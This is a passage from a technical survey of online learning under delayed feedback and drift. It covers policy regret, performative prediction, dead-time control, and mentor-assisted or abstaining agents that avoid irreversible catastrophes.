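Studies of data streams come closer to that question. In these studies, a classifier labels cases as they arrive, for example marking payments as fraudulent or normal, and learns the true labels later. In *When Does Oversampling Help?*, Awad and Sengar (2026) divided the label delay by the length of the period over which the correct rule changes. If the target crosses its whole range during that period, this ratio equals dv/D in the rules above.

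Awad and Sengar tested 15 classifiers on six artificial and six real streams. One family of artificial streams changed gradually over 10,000 cases, and the researchers set the delay to a quarter of that period, the whole of it, or twice its length. For the real streams, they could not calculate the ratio of delay to period of change, which is the main input to the rules. Even with the complete data, nobody knew when or how quickly these streams had changed, so the researchers used delays of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 per cent of each stream's length instead.

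The study compared two remedies for late labels. Oversampling creates artificial examples of a rare class, such as fraud. When labels arrive late, these examples may copy an outdated pattern and make the classifier worse. Re-evaluation makes a second prediction for a case before its label arrives, using a model that has since learned from 100 more labels.

Re-evaluation recovered accuracy lost to delay on changing streams but made no difference on stable ones. Oversampling added a detectable benefit in only one of the tests on real data. The methods that offered the best value on artificial streams were not reliably the best on real ones, where the best choice depended on the pattern of change. But re-evaluation makes a second prediction later, so it helps only if someone can still reverse the original decision.

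The effect on stable and changing streams agrees qualitatively with the theory, in which delay does lasting harm only if something changes during the wait. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* cites a 2026 study in which Parreira and Prati also found that measured accuracy fell as delays grew, across eleven datasets and seven levels of delay. Neither result shows whether the loss grows in proportion to the delay, its square root or some other function of it.

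Monitoring incoming cases can only partly replace labels. Awad and Sengar distinguish changes in the mix of cases from changes in the correct answer for a given case. A shift towards larger payments is visible in the incoming data at once, but if fraudsters start making payments that look exactly like normal ones, only the delayed labels can reveal it.

### Simulations that vary delay and drift

In *Delayed Feedback in Online Non-Convex Optimization*, Lara and Vega (2025) varied delay and drift separately in simulations. They used delayed gradient descent on non-convex losses whose gradient at any point still gives some guidance towards the minimum. They drew each delay at random between zero and a maximum, and averaged each result over 20 runs.

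In one experiment the minimum stayed fixed, and in another it moved in steps that became shorter over time. Lara and Vega recorded the settling time, which is the first round in which the error fell below a threshold. The table compares it with the algorithm's step size, which they chose from their theory and reduced as the maximum delay grew. All ratios are relative to immediate feedback.

| Longest report age | Fixed minimum: rounds to settle | Ratio | Inverse step size | Moving minimum: rounds to settle | Ratio | Inverse step size |
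|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,476 | 1 | 1 | 78 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 6,707 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 1,862 | 24 | 23 |
| 10 | 10,015 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 5,328 | 68 | 67 |
| 20 | 14,469 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 15,728 | 202 | 190 |

The settling times are almost exactly proportional to the inverse of the step size. With a fixed minimum, they grow roughly like the square root of the delay, as the theory predicts. A further experiment with report ages of up to 200 rounds stayed within about 3 per cent of the same pattern. But the pattern comes from the step size Lara and Vega chose. When they made the game ten times as long, their formula reduced the step size by a factor of √10, or about 3.16. At a report age of 20, the settling time rose by about the same factor, from 14,469 to 45,694 rounds, although the delay had not changed.

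The simulations confirm that a learner is slower in proportion to its caution, but they do not show that the caution was necessary. Testing this would require trying many step sizes at each delay and comparing the best results.

Settling takes much longer for the moving minimum for a similar reason. In theory, the step size for the smoother losses in that experiment should shrink roughly like (d + 1)^(−3/2). Lara and Vega state a regret bound of order (d + 1)P for such losses, but their derivation divides the path length by the step size, and the final formula omits this division. Restoring it gives a bound of order (d + 1)^(3/2) × P, so a longer delay would reduce the tolerable drift more sharply than the stated bound suggests.

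To study drift, they kept the maximum report age at 5 rounds and varied how quickly the minimum's steps became shorter. Regret rose with path length, as predicted, and grew sublinearly in every case except the one with the most movement. Settling time rose by only 57 per cent between the least and the most movement, from 1,867 to 2,939 rounds. According to the description of the steps, path length should have risen about a thousandfold over the same range, from roughly 10 to more than 11,000.

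Settling time is a poor measure of tracking because it records only when the error first becomes small. The description also seems to overstate how much the target moves. In the fastest case, the target's steps would still be about half the radius of the allowed set after 20,000 rounds, and a learner that takes small steps could hardly follow such a target to within the tiny error reported. The sweep therefore supports the direction of the predicted effect, but it cannot confirm that regret grows with the square root of delay times drift.

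## When the learner's own actions move the target

The rules for the required delay take the drift rate as given. They also assume, as the definition of regret does, that the comparator faces the same losses as the learner. This is reasonable for weather, which does not respond to forecasts. But customers, suppliers and opponents do respond to what the learner does, so different actions would have led to different later losses. Many regret bounds remain true in such environments, but low regret no longer means that the learner did well.

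### A price setter with no regret

Suppose a shop charges either 6 or 10 for an item each day. Customers remember yesterday's price, and many refuse to pay 10 if the item cost 6 the day before. The table gives the shop's revenue for the day.

| Yesterday's price | Revenue at 6 today | Revenue at 10 today |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 600 | 500 |
| 10 | 900 | 1,000 |

The shop starts at 6, and every evening it learns exactly what each price would have earned that day. Charging 10 would have earned 100 less from each day's customers, so the shop keeps charging 6 and earns 600 a day. By the usual measure, it has no regret. Yet if it had always charged 10, it would have earned 1,000 a day from the second day on.

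Faster feedback would not help, because the reports are already immediate and exact. The shop would have to charge 10 for two days in a row to discover the better policy, and accept a loss of 100 on the first day.

### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed a measure that captures the shop's mistake. They write each loss as a function of all the actions so far. The two measures against a fixed action y are then

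Usual regret = Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, xₜ) − min over y of Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y)

Policy regret = Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min over y of Σ fₜ(y, …, y)

The usual regret formula evaluates the comparator's actions in an environment that is reacting to the learner's actions, which no real player could arrange. A learner can reduce its usual regret by triggering reactions that make every alternative equally bad. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise concludes that the usual measure has no natural interpretation against an adaptive adversary. Policy regret compares how the learner did with how it would have done if it had played y from the start. With revenue scaled so that 1,000 equals 1, the shop has a usual regret of zero and a policy regret of about 0.4 per round.

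No algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adaptive adversary. To prove this, Arora and colleagues take an action that the learner has some positive probability p of choosing first. If the learner does choose it first, every later loss is 1 whatever the learner does. Otherwise, every later loss is 0. The learner's expected loss over T rounds is about pT, while a different fixed action would have had zero loss. With two actions, the adversary can pick one for which p is at least 1/2. The learner's usual regret is still zero because it doesn't count the irreversible harm done by the first choice.

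An adversary can also defeat a learner without punishing its first move. Exp3, a standard bandit algorithm, chooses arms at random and gradually favours those with lower losses. If the adversary sets each arm's loss to the probability that Exp3 would play it, the probabilities even out. With two arms, Exp3 then loses about 1/2 per round, while a player who always chose the same arm would have an average loss near zero.

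### Environments that forget

Learning is possible if the loss depends only on the current action and the previous m actions. Arora and colleagues' learner repeats each action for a batch of τ rounds and passes the average loss to an ordinary bandit algorithm. Earlier batches can influence only the first m rounds of a new one. If the ordinary algorithm has regret R(J) over J rounds, then for τ greater than m

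Policy regret ≤ τ × R(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ

For K arms, the best batch length gives policy regret of order T^(2/3). Suppose the shop's customers remember prices for seven days and the shop uses Exp3, whose standard regret bound is about 3.1√J for two prices. For a horizon of 10,000 days, the best batch is then about 59 days and the regret bound is 0.36 per day, only slightly below the 0.4 that the shop loses by never experimenting. For a horizon of a million days, the bound falls to 0.08 per day.

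The table shows how the best possible rates depend on the environment's memory. The values are for T = 10,000 and omit constants and logarithms.

| Environment | Full information | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Does not react | √T = 100 | √T = 100 |
| Charges for each change of action | √T = 100 | T^(2/3) = 464 |
| Remembers a fixed number of actions | T^(2/3) = 464 | T^(2/3) = 464 |
| Remembers everything | T = 10,000 | T = 10,000 |

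Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) proved in *Bandits with Switching Costs* that T^(2/3) regret is unavoidable with bandit feedback, up to logarithmic factors, even if the environment reacts to the learner only by adding a cost for switching actions. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) extended the lower bound to full information when the environment has a more general bounded memory. *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (2026) sharpened the rate for switching costs to (T/log T)^(2/3).

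Repeating each action for a whole batch slows tracking, just as resetting the inspector's threshold infrequently does. Arora and colleagues also analysed a comparator that switches Γ times. The policy regret bound is then of order (m + 1)(KΓ)^(1/3)T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, compared with √(KΓT) for the usual regret. With four arms, ten changes and 10,000 rounds, √(KΓT) is about 630, and the policy regret bound is about 1,600 before multiplying by m + 1.

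### Models that change their own data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied predictive models that influence the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They distinguish two goals:

- A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that this model produces.
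- A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that the other model would itself produce.

In the pricing example, always charging 6 and always charging 10 are both stable, so both have zero regret by the usual measure. Only always charging 10 is optimal and has zero policy regret as well.

Even an optimal model may make inaccurate predictions. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a feature shifts a coin's probability of heads away from 1/2, and the forecast shifts it further in the same direction. If the feature alone shifts the probability by 0.2 and the forecast adds a fifth of the shift it predicts, the stable forecast is a shift of 0.25, which is accurate. The optimal forecast is a shift of 0.33, although the true shift is then only 0.27. The exaggeration makes the coin more predictable, which lowers the expected squared error by more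 than the inaccuracy raises it.

### When repeated retraining settles

A common response to changing data is to retrain the model on the latest data, deploy it and repeat. Whether this settles depends on the sensitivity ε, which is the most that the data can move per unit of change in the model. Perdomo and colleagues measure the movement of the data by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that data points must travel to turn one distribution into the other. Let γ be the smallest curvature of the loss, and let β be the most its gradient can change per unit of movement in the data or the model. Each retraining then moves the model at most

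r = εβ/γ

times as far as the one before. If r is below 1, the moves shrink and the model converges to a unique stable point.

Suppose the inspector's suppliers adjust their parts so that the right threshold is always 0.3 + εx, where x is the inspector's current threshold. With squared errors, β equals γ, so r = ε. If ε = 0.5 and the inspector starts at 0.3, repeated retraining moves the threshold to 0.45, 0.525 and 0.5625, approaching 0.6. If ε is 1 or more, the target moves at least as far as the inspector's threshold does, and the threshold rises until it reaches the top of its range.

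This result requires a curved loss. Perdomo and colleagues constructed an example with a linear loss in which retraining jumps between the two ends of the range forever, however weak the reaction. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) does not require the loss to be convex in the model's parameters, and instead assumes that the data respond smoothly to the model's predictions.

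Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, removed all assumptions about how people react. They proved that if a learner picks at random among all the models that a no-regret algorithm has produced, the mixture is stable to within the average regret. For gradient descent with convex losses, the gap is at most 1.5GD/√T, or 0.015 for the inspector after 10,000 rounds. The result explains why ordinary algorithms tend to avoid runaway feedback, but it guarantees only stability. Farina and Perdomo note that a stable solution can have the highest possible loss once the reaction is included. The shop that always charges 6 is an example if its only alternative is always to charge 10.

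### Reactions that build up or arrive late

People may take several rounds to react fully to a new model. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the new data depend on both the model and the previous data, each with sensitivity ε. Retraining then settles if

ε(1 + β/γ) < 1

For squared errors, the limit on ε falls from 1 to 1/2. In their example, the outcome in each round is 1 + ε × (previous outcome) + ε × (current model). With ε = 0.6, a one-unit change in the model moves the outcome by 0.6 in the first round. If the model then stays fixed, the outcome eventually moves by 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 1.5. Retraining would look safe in a one-round test, but each retraining would move the model 1.2 times as far as the last.

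A reaction that is only delayed does less damage. Brown and colleagues also considered k groups of people, where the first group responds to the current model, the second to the previous one, and so on. The condition for convergence is still ε < γ/β, but convergence takes longer. They simulated three such groups with data from a credit-scoring competition. Retraining every round converged in fewer rounds than waiting for all the groups to catch up, but waiting required fewer retrainings when reactions were weak or moderate.

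Late reports have a similar effect on the inspector. With a delay of d rounds, the gap to the stable threshold is multiplied by ε only once every d + 1 rounds. If ε = 0.5, the gap falls below 1 per cent of its initial size after 7 rounds with immediate reports and after 70 rounds with a delay of 9. The delay does not change which values of ε allow the threshold to settle.

### Drift that grows with optimization

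If a learner changes its model by a distance u each round, those changes can move the data by up to εu per round. The drift rate therefore depends partly on how hard the learner optimizes.

Consider a lender that revises the weights of its credit-scoring model every week to increase profit. It also corrects its approval cut-off, on a scale from 0 to 1, as repayment records arrive. Applicants adapt to the new weights, and the right cut-off moves by ε for each unit of change in the weights, always in the same direction. If the records are exact and the lender uses the newest one, the cut-off is off by

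(d + 1)(v₀ + εu)

where v₀ is the drift from outside causes. The table uses ε = 0.5.

| Report age, d + 1 | Change in weights per week, u | Error with no outside drift | Error with v₀ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 weeks | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 10 weeks | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 10 weeks | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 10 weeks | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

Halving the report age halves the error if the lender keeps revising at the same speed. If the faster reports lead it to revise twice as fast, the only remaining gain is in the part of the error that comes from outside drift. The worst-case rule gives the same result because it also depends on the product of report age and drift rate.

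With noisy records, the lender is worse off than before. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 and there is no outside drift, the earlier window formula gives an error of about 0.19 in the first row and 0.21 in the third. Faster drift leaves fewer recent records to average.

A reporting deadline therefore has to come with a limit on how fast the lender changes its weights. To keep the error from exact records below 0.1 with v₀ = 0.001, the lender can change its weights by at most 0.008 a week when records are 20 weeks old and 0.018 when they are 10 weeks old. These figures assume the reaction is proportional to the change in weights. If it grew with the square of the change, doubling the weekly change would require cutting the age of the records to a quarter.

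Perdomo and colleagues' analysis of gradient descent has a related trade-off, in which larger steps lower the sensitivity that their convergence guarantee allows. With β = γ = 1, the limit is 0.5/(1 + 1.5η), where η is the step size, so it is 0.43 for a step size of 0.1 and 0.2 for a step size of 1. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) describes a similar trade-off in deployment. A learner that deploys every small update at once may cause so much drift that it struggles to converge, but one that never deploys cannot find a stable model.

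### Replacing the drift budget

The bounds in earlier sections treat the path length as a property of a comparator in an environment that does not react. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, separated outside drift from drift that the learner causes. In their model, a share α of each round's data comes from an outside source that changes over time, and the rest reacts to the current model. Retraining then shrinks the distance to the current stable point by a factor of

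r = (1 − α)εβ/γ

per round. Outside data weaken the feedback, so retraining can settle even when people react more strongly. If α is constant and r is below 1, the results can be written as

Regret against the moving stable points ≤ L/(1 − r) × (initial distance + path length)

Path length ≤ αβ/(γ(1 − r)) × total outside drift

where L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the model, including the effect of the reaction. The path length is now a consequence of two other quantities, the outside drift and the sensitivity. Because 1 − r appears in both formulas, the reaction multiplies the contribution of outside drift by 1/(1 − r)², if L stays the same. With α = 0.5 and β = γ, this factor is 2.8 for a sensitivity of 0.8 and 100 for a sensitivity of 1.8.

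Lee and Zrnic tested the model on credit data from 30,000 people with simulated reactions. When the outside source changed at random each round, regret was lower if its share shrank quickly. When the source was fixed, regret was lower if its share stayed large. Something similar happens when developers retrain language models on text generated by earlier models. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reviews evidence that such retraining can degrade the models and that fresh or accumulated real data can stabilize the process.

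Tracking the moving optimal point is harder. Lee and Zrnic's algorithm deploys two slightly different models in each round to estimate how the reaction changes the loss. Its regret is of order n√T(1 + P), where n is the number of parameters and P is the path length of the optimal points. The guarantee requires the loss to remain convex once the reaction is included, and a strong reaction can violate that condition.

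Sensitivity may be no easier to know in advance than the drift rate. Brown and colleagues see no clear way to check in practice whether a fixed pattern of reaction exists, let alone measure its strength. Existing data can also be misleading. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses a worst case in which an app's existing users behave as the model predicts while the wider population does the opposite.

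### Reaction and delay together

Recent work on games combines reactive opponents with late feedback. In *Optimal Learning in Games with Arbitrary Delays*, Esposito, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026) gave an algorithm for two players whose losses always sum to zero and change smoothly with their actions. Against any opponent, its regret has the usual order √(T + total delay). If both players use it, the regret is only of order σ + 1, where σ is again the largest number of outstanding reports. Ignoring constants, these bounds are about 700 and 50 for a delay of 49 rounds and a horizon of T = 10,000.

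The improvement is possible because an opponent who uses the same algorithm changes its actions gradually, so old gradients predict new ones well. A reactive environment can therefore be easier than the worst case. But Esposito and colleagues measure regret against the actions the opponent actually took, so the bound does not account for how the opponent would have responded to a different strategy.

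Abdullah and colleagues consider convex losses that depend on the learner's current action and its previous m actions. The comparator's losses likewise depend on its own past actions, and the comparator may change over time. Each action affects the loss in its own round and in the next m rounds, so the learner cannot calculate the action's full effect until m rounds later. They sum the gradients of these losses with respect to that action and treat the sum as a single report with a delay of m. This lets them apply their dynamic regret bound for delayed feedback, with m as the delay d.

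If an action affects the target for m rounds and reports arrive d rounds late, the learner sees the action's full effect only after m + d rounds. For a shop whose customers remember prices for 30 days, cutting the delay in sales reports from 10 days to 5 reduces the wait only from 40 days to 35, because most of the wait is for customers to react.

This approach requires the learner to know how each past action contributed to the current loss, which a shop could not read directly from its sales figures. Abdullah and colleagues also assume that the adversary fixes the loss functions in advance, so the environment can react only to the last m actions and only in ways that those functions describe.

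## When errors persist or grow before they are corrected

In the standard bounds, the loss in one round is at most GD, and a mistake in one round does not damage the next. A learner can therefore always limit its losses by ignoring late reports, as the inspector does by staying at 0.5. Even where the target reacts to the learner, most of the guarantees above assume that the reaction fades or settles. But a leak left alone gets worse and an infection spreads, so the harm from a delay can also depend on how the error changes during the wait.

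### Errors that grow during the wait

Suppose a machine in the inspector's factory slips out of alignment. Let x(t) be the misalignment on day t. Wear multiplies it by a each day, a random shock w(t) with mean zero and variance 1 adds to it, and an operator makes a correction u(t):

x(t + 1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

Measurements are exact but arrive d days late, so the operator chooses u(t) knowing the misalignment only up to day t − d. Applying the equation d + 1 times, starting from the latest measurement, gives

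x(t + 1) = [a^(d+1)·x(t − d) + u(t) + a·u(t − 1) + … + a^d·u(t − d)] + w(t) + a·w(t − 1) + … + a^d·w(t − d)

The operator knows everything in the brackets except u(t), and can choose u(t) to make the bracket zero. The last d + 1 shocks remain. They are independent of everything the operator has seen, so no method of control can remove them, and the smallest achievable variance is

1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a^(2d)

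The table gives this variance, with its square root, the typical error, in parentheses.

| Delay d | Errors fade, a = 0.95 | Errors persist, a = 1 | Errors grow, a = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| 10 | 6.9 (2.6) | 11 (3.3) | 18.8 (4.3) |
| 50 | 10.2 (3.2) | 51 (7.1) | 1,405 (37) |
| 100 | 10.3 (3.2) | 101 (10) | 186,000 (431) |

If errors fade, the variance never exceeds 10.3, however late the measurements are. If they persist, the typical error with a delay of d days is √(d + 1), the same as for an inspector whose target moves in random directions. If they grow by 5 per cent a day, the typical error is only slightly larger than in the persistent case when the delay is 10 days, but five times as large when it is 50. Ignoring the measurements is safe only if errors fade. Without corrections, the typical misalignment after 200 days is about 14 if errors persist (a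 = 1) and about 54,000 if they grow by 5 per cent a day (a = 1.05).

To find the longest tolerable delay, let V be the largest acceptable variance. For a above 1, the sum stays below V if

d + 1 ≤ ln(1 + V(a² − 1)) / (2 ln a)

If the factory can accept a typical error of 10, V is 100, and the limit on d + 1 is 100 days for a = 1 but 24 days for a = 1.05. If it can accept a typical error of 20, the limits are 400 and 38 days. Doubling the acceptable error therefore quadruples the limit when errors persist, but adds only about 14 days when they grow by 5 per cent a day, roughly the time an error takes to double. When errors grow, the tolerable delay depends largely on this doubling time.

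The exponential penalty for delay does not require random shocks. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Online Optimization with Feedback Delay and Nonlinear Switching Cost*, studied a learner whose costs depend on its previous actions and who gets feedback k rounds late. They measured performance by the competitive ratio, the learner's total cost divided by the lowest cost possible in hindsight. Their algorithm's ratio is of order L^(2k), where L limits how sharply the cost responds to past actions, and they proved that this dependence on L and k is tight. The result also applies to control problems with adversarial disturbances. With L = 1.05, L^(2k) is 2.7 at a delay of 10 rounds and 131 at 50.

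### How accurately the operator must know the machine

The minimum variance is finite at every delay, but only an operator who knows the machine perfectly can achieve it. Suppose each correction really has g times its intended effect. Working through the same equations shows that, apart from new shocks,

x(t + 1) = (1 − g) × a^(d+1) × x(t − d)

The uncorrected part of each error grows until the next correction based on it takes effect. The misalignment stays under control only if |1 − g|, the proportion by which the operator misjudges a correction's effect, is less than a^(−(d+1)). For a = 1.05, this limit is 58 per cent at a delay of 10, 8 per cent at 50 and 0.7 per cent at 100. It halves each time the delay increases by the time an error takes to double. If errors persist without growing, the limit doesn't depend on the delay.

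Control engineers call the delay "dead time" and have rules for how much of it an unstable system can tolerate. Casella (2020), in *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled on the basis of daily test reports?*, applied one to governments that hoped to hold the epidemic on a planned path by tightening and loosening restrictions as test results came in. The rule, from a 2000 paper by Karl Johan Åström, requires that

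growth rate × delay < 0.156

or, equivalently, that the delay be less than about 0.225 doubling times. It comes from requiring that feedback never amplify a disturbance by more than a factor of two, which leaves some room for errors in the model.

Casella fitted a simple epidemic model to data from China, Italy, France and the UK. After the first restrictions or changes in behaviour, cases doubled every 4.3 to 5.8 days, so the rule allows a delay of only 1.0 to 1.3 days. The fitted delay from the start of infectiousness to the reported result was 9 to 12 days, and decisions would take another 2 to 4 days. With these delays, feedback control is feasible only if each infected person infects fewer than about 1.1 others. Halving the delay would raise that limit only to 1.2. *Planning interventions in a controlled pandemic* (2022) also found that feedback control becomes unstable if the delay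 is too long compared with the average infectious period.

The rule is a design standard for linear controllers, and Casella points out that no theorem extends it to every policy. For the machine with a = 1.05, the rule would allow a delay of about 3 days, although an operator with perfect knowledge could keep the typical error near 4 with a delay of 10 days.

Strong restrictions avoid the problem by making the epidemic shrink, which corresponds to reducing a below 1. Cases still overshoot because of the delay, but they don't grow without limit. In Casella's model, active cases in Italy peaked at 8 times their level when lockdown began, and in France at 10 times, so a government that waits until hospitals are nearly full has waited far too long.

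### Corrections that make the error worse

Late corrections can create growing errors even in a system that is stable when left alone. Suppose the inspector's target stays still and x(t) is the distance of the threshold from it, with no limit on the range. Each report gives the error of d days ago, and the inspector removes a fraction η of that old error from the current threshold:

x(t + 1) = x(t) − η·x(t − d)

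With η = 0.5 and a delay of 3 days, an inspector whose threshold starts 1 unit too high keeps lowering it after it has passed the target, because the reports still reflect the earlier, higher threshold. The error swings to −1.25, then to +1.5, and the swings keep growing. With immediate reports, the same rule would halve the error every day.

Giladi, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2019), in *At Stability's Edge*, derived the largest stable η. Solutions of the equation are combinations of terms zᵗ, where z satisfies

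z^(d+1) − z^d + η = 0, or z^d(1 − z) = η

The error dies out if every such z, real or complex, has size less than 1. At the edge of stability, some z lies on the unit circle at an angle θ. The size of 1 − z is then 2 sin(θ/2), so η = 2 sin(θ/2). The left-hand side must also be a positive real number, and the smallest angle that makes it one is θ = π/(2d + 1). The limit is therefore

η < 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)) ≈ π/(2d + 1)

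where the approximation holds for d of at least 1. At the limit, the error swings back and forth once every 4d + 2 rounds.

| Delay d | Largest stable η | Rounds per full swing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 14 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 42 |
| 50 | 0.031 | 202 |

The *Mixed-gradients Distributed Filtered Reference Least Mean Square Algorithm* (2025), a method for cancelling noise with several linked processors, has the same sine formula for its step size under communication delays. *IGT-OMD* (2026) uses the same equation for online learning and guarantees stability under the simpler condition η ≤ 1/(2d), a bound about a third of the exact limit.

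Giladi and colleagues studied the training of neural networks on many computers at once, where a gradient may be out of date by the time it reaches the shared model. They trained an image classifier without delay until it settled, then added delays and recorded the largest step size at which it stayed settled. That step size was inversely proportional to the delay, as the formula predicts. In another test, with ten kinds of image and a delay of 32 updates, training with the original step size gave 10 per cent accuracy, no better than guessing. Reducing the step size in proportion to the delay raised accuracy to 88.6 per cent, compared with 90.4 per cent for comparable training without delay.

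On a larger image dataset, training failed completely even with the step size reduced in proportion to the square root of the delay. The regret bounds for a fixed comparator lead to the same square-root scaling, but their steps also shrink as the horizon grows and are usually small enough to be stable. At a delay of 100 and a horizon of 10,000, the step was 0.0007, well below the stability limit of 0.016 for a loss with curvature 1. A learner that tracks a steadily moving target cannot keep shrinking its step size. In the earlier noisy tracking example, the best step without delay was 0.0126. A learner that kept this step and applied old errors to its current estimate would become unstable at a delay of about 125 rounds.

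Growth and overcorrection together leave a narrow range of workable corrections. If the machine's operator removes a fraction η of the latest reported misalignment, η must be above 0.05 to outpace growth of 5 per cent. At a delay of 10, η must also be below about 0.12 to avoid overcorrection. The two limits meet at a delay of 20, or about 1.4 doubling times, and no fraction works at longer delays.

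An operator who records past corrections can do better. If a report shows that the machine was 2 units off three days ago, and the operator has since corrected for those 2 units, no further correction is needed. The minimum-variance method accounts for past corrections exactly. The operator can also make one correction and wait to see its effect before making the next. *A Tight Convergence Analysis for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Delayed Updates* (2018) proves that, without noise, gradient descent that applies every late gradient as it arrives has no better guarantee than this simple strategy.

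All these methods assume that a correction can be as large as necessary. When corrections are limited, a long delay can make an error permanent. Suppose the operator can move the machine by at most 5 units a day. With a = 1.05, a misalignment above 100 grows by more than 5 a day, so the operator can never bring it back. At a delay of 50, the typical error is already 37 with ideal control, and a fairly ordinary run of shocks could push it past 100. At a delay of 10, the typical error is 4.3, and it is practically impossible for shocks to push it that far.

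### Why trial and error fails

Some errors are permanent from the start. Most learning algorithms find out which actions are bad by trying them and make up for the early losses later, but a self-driving car cannot make up for a fatal crash by driving well afterwards. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example similar to the one in Arora and colleagues' proof, where the first action fixes all later rewards and the agent can only guess which action to take. Faster feedback would not help, because even immediate feedback comes after the action.

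The total risk has to be small, so low average regret is also the wrong goal. A sublinear regret bound allows the total to grow without limit. An agent with a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in each round has a low average loss, but its chance of getting through 10,000 rounds without one is about 1 in 22,000.

### Asking before acting

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) give the agent a mentor. In each round the agent sees an input, such as a patient's condition, and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows the right action for that input. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding it in every round. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. The agent never observes a payoff, because in reality one can see whether a catastrophe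 happened but not how likely it was.

The agent needs a way to apply the mentor's advice to new inputs. The paper assumes "local generalization", which means that if the agent takes the mentor's action for one input and uses it on another, the added risk is at most L times the distance between the two inputs.

This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that if the agent asks the mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds, its worst-case regret approaches 1, so it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections, each with its own right action. With 10,000 sections, a million rounds and L = 1, a wrong action carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000. If the agent asks 1,000 questions, it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong about half the time there. These risks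 add up over the million rounds, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 75,000.

The positive result also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One version requires a finite VC dimension and inputs with enough randomness that they cannot concentrate on a few difficult cases. The other lets an adversary choose the inputs but requires a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of complexity. The algorithm has two parts:

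- It keeps a weight for each candidate policy, asks the mentor in a few randomly chosen rounds, and reduces the weights of policies that disagree with the answers. This limits the number of mistakes.
- Before acting, it checks whether the mentor has recommended the same action for a similar input. If not, it asks. This limits the risk from each mistake.

For inputs with n numerical features, total regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), up to logarithms and factors for the complexity of the class and the spread of the inputs. Total regret and the share of rounds with questions both go to zero, but slowly unless n is small. Without those factors, the regret over a million rounds is 0.01 with one feature and 0.52 with ten, and the number of questions rises from 100,000 to about 720,000.

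### Living with the consequences

This model covers only avoiding catastrophe. The 2025 follow-up adds ordinary rewards and lets each action affect which situation comes next. The agent is never reset and may be unable to return to an earlier state. Regret compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and then faces the results of the mentor's own actions. Like policy regret, it therefore counts the loss from ending up in a bad situation.

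Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues proved that an agent can achieve sublinear regret with a sublinear number of questions, under local generalization and the usual conditions for learning the mentor's policy. The main step is to show that an algorithm that avoids every possible catastrophe also earns high rewards. Because the agent never sees payoffs, its guarantee holds for any definition of catastrophe, including entering a particular set of states. The agent is therefore almost as likely as the mentor to be in any given set of states. If the catastrophe regret is r, the difference between the states the agent and mentor reach changes the expected reward by at most about r per round, and by at most (T + 1)r in total.

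The bound on total regret is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring logarithms and other factors. To halve the corresponding bound on average regret, the agent needs 16 times as many rounds with one feature (n = 1) and about 4 million times as many with ten. The agent also needs a reliable measure of which situations are similar. An earlier version of the paper calls the corresponding practical task, detecting unfamiliar inputs, "a very unsolved problem".

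In both papers the mentor answers before the agent acts, so the relevant delay is the mentor's response time. An earlier version of the follow-up acknowledges that a mentor may not respond promptly. An agent could wait for the answer only if waiting is safe. The mentor's policy is fixed, so its advice never goes out of date. If the right action for the same input kept changing, the agent would have to keep asking and could not become self-sufficient.

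### Learning when to do nothing

Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, replace the mentor with a safe default. The agent can abstain, which always gives a reward of 0, or follow an existing policy. The policy's reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. This reward is positive in one fully familiar situation and changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. The inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution.

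Caution is necessary because an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough. But caution stops helping when every input is at a distance T from the familiar situation. No agent can then guarantee sublinear regret, because acting once might lose about LT, and never acting might give up a reward of 1 in every round.

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm abstains whenever an input is more than about ln T from the familiar situation. It divides the remaining region into small cells and acts in each one until the results show that acting there is harmful, after which it abstains in that cell permanently. Its expected regret is of order

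(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × (probability of an input beyond ln T)

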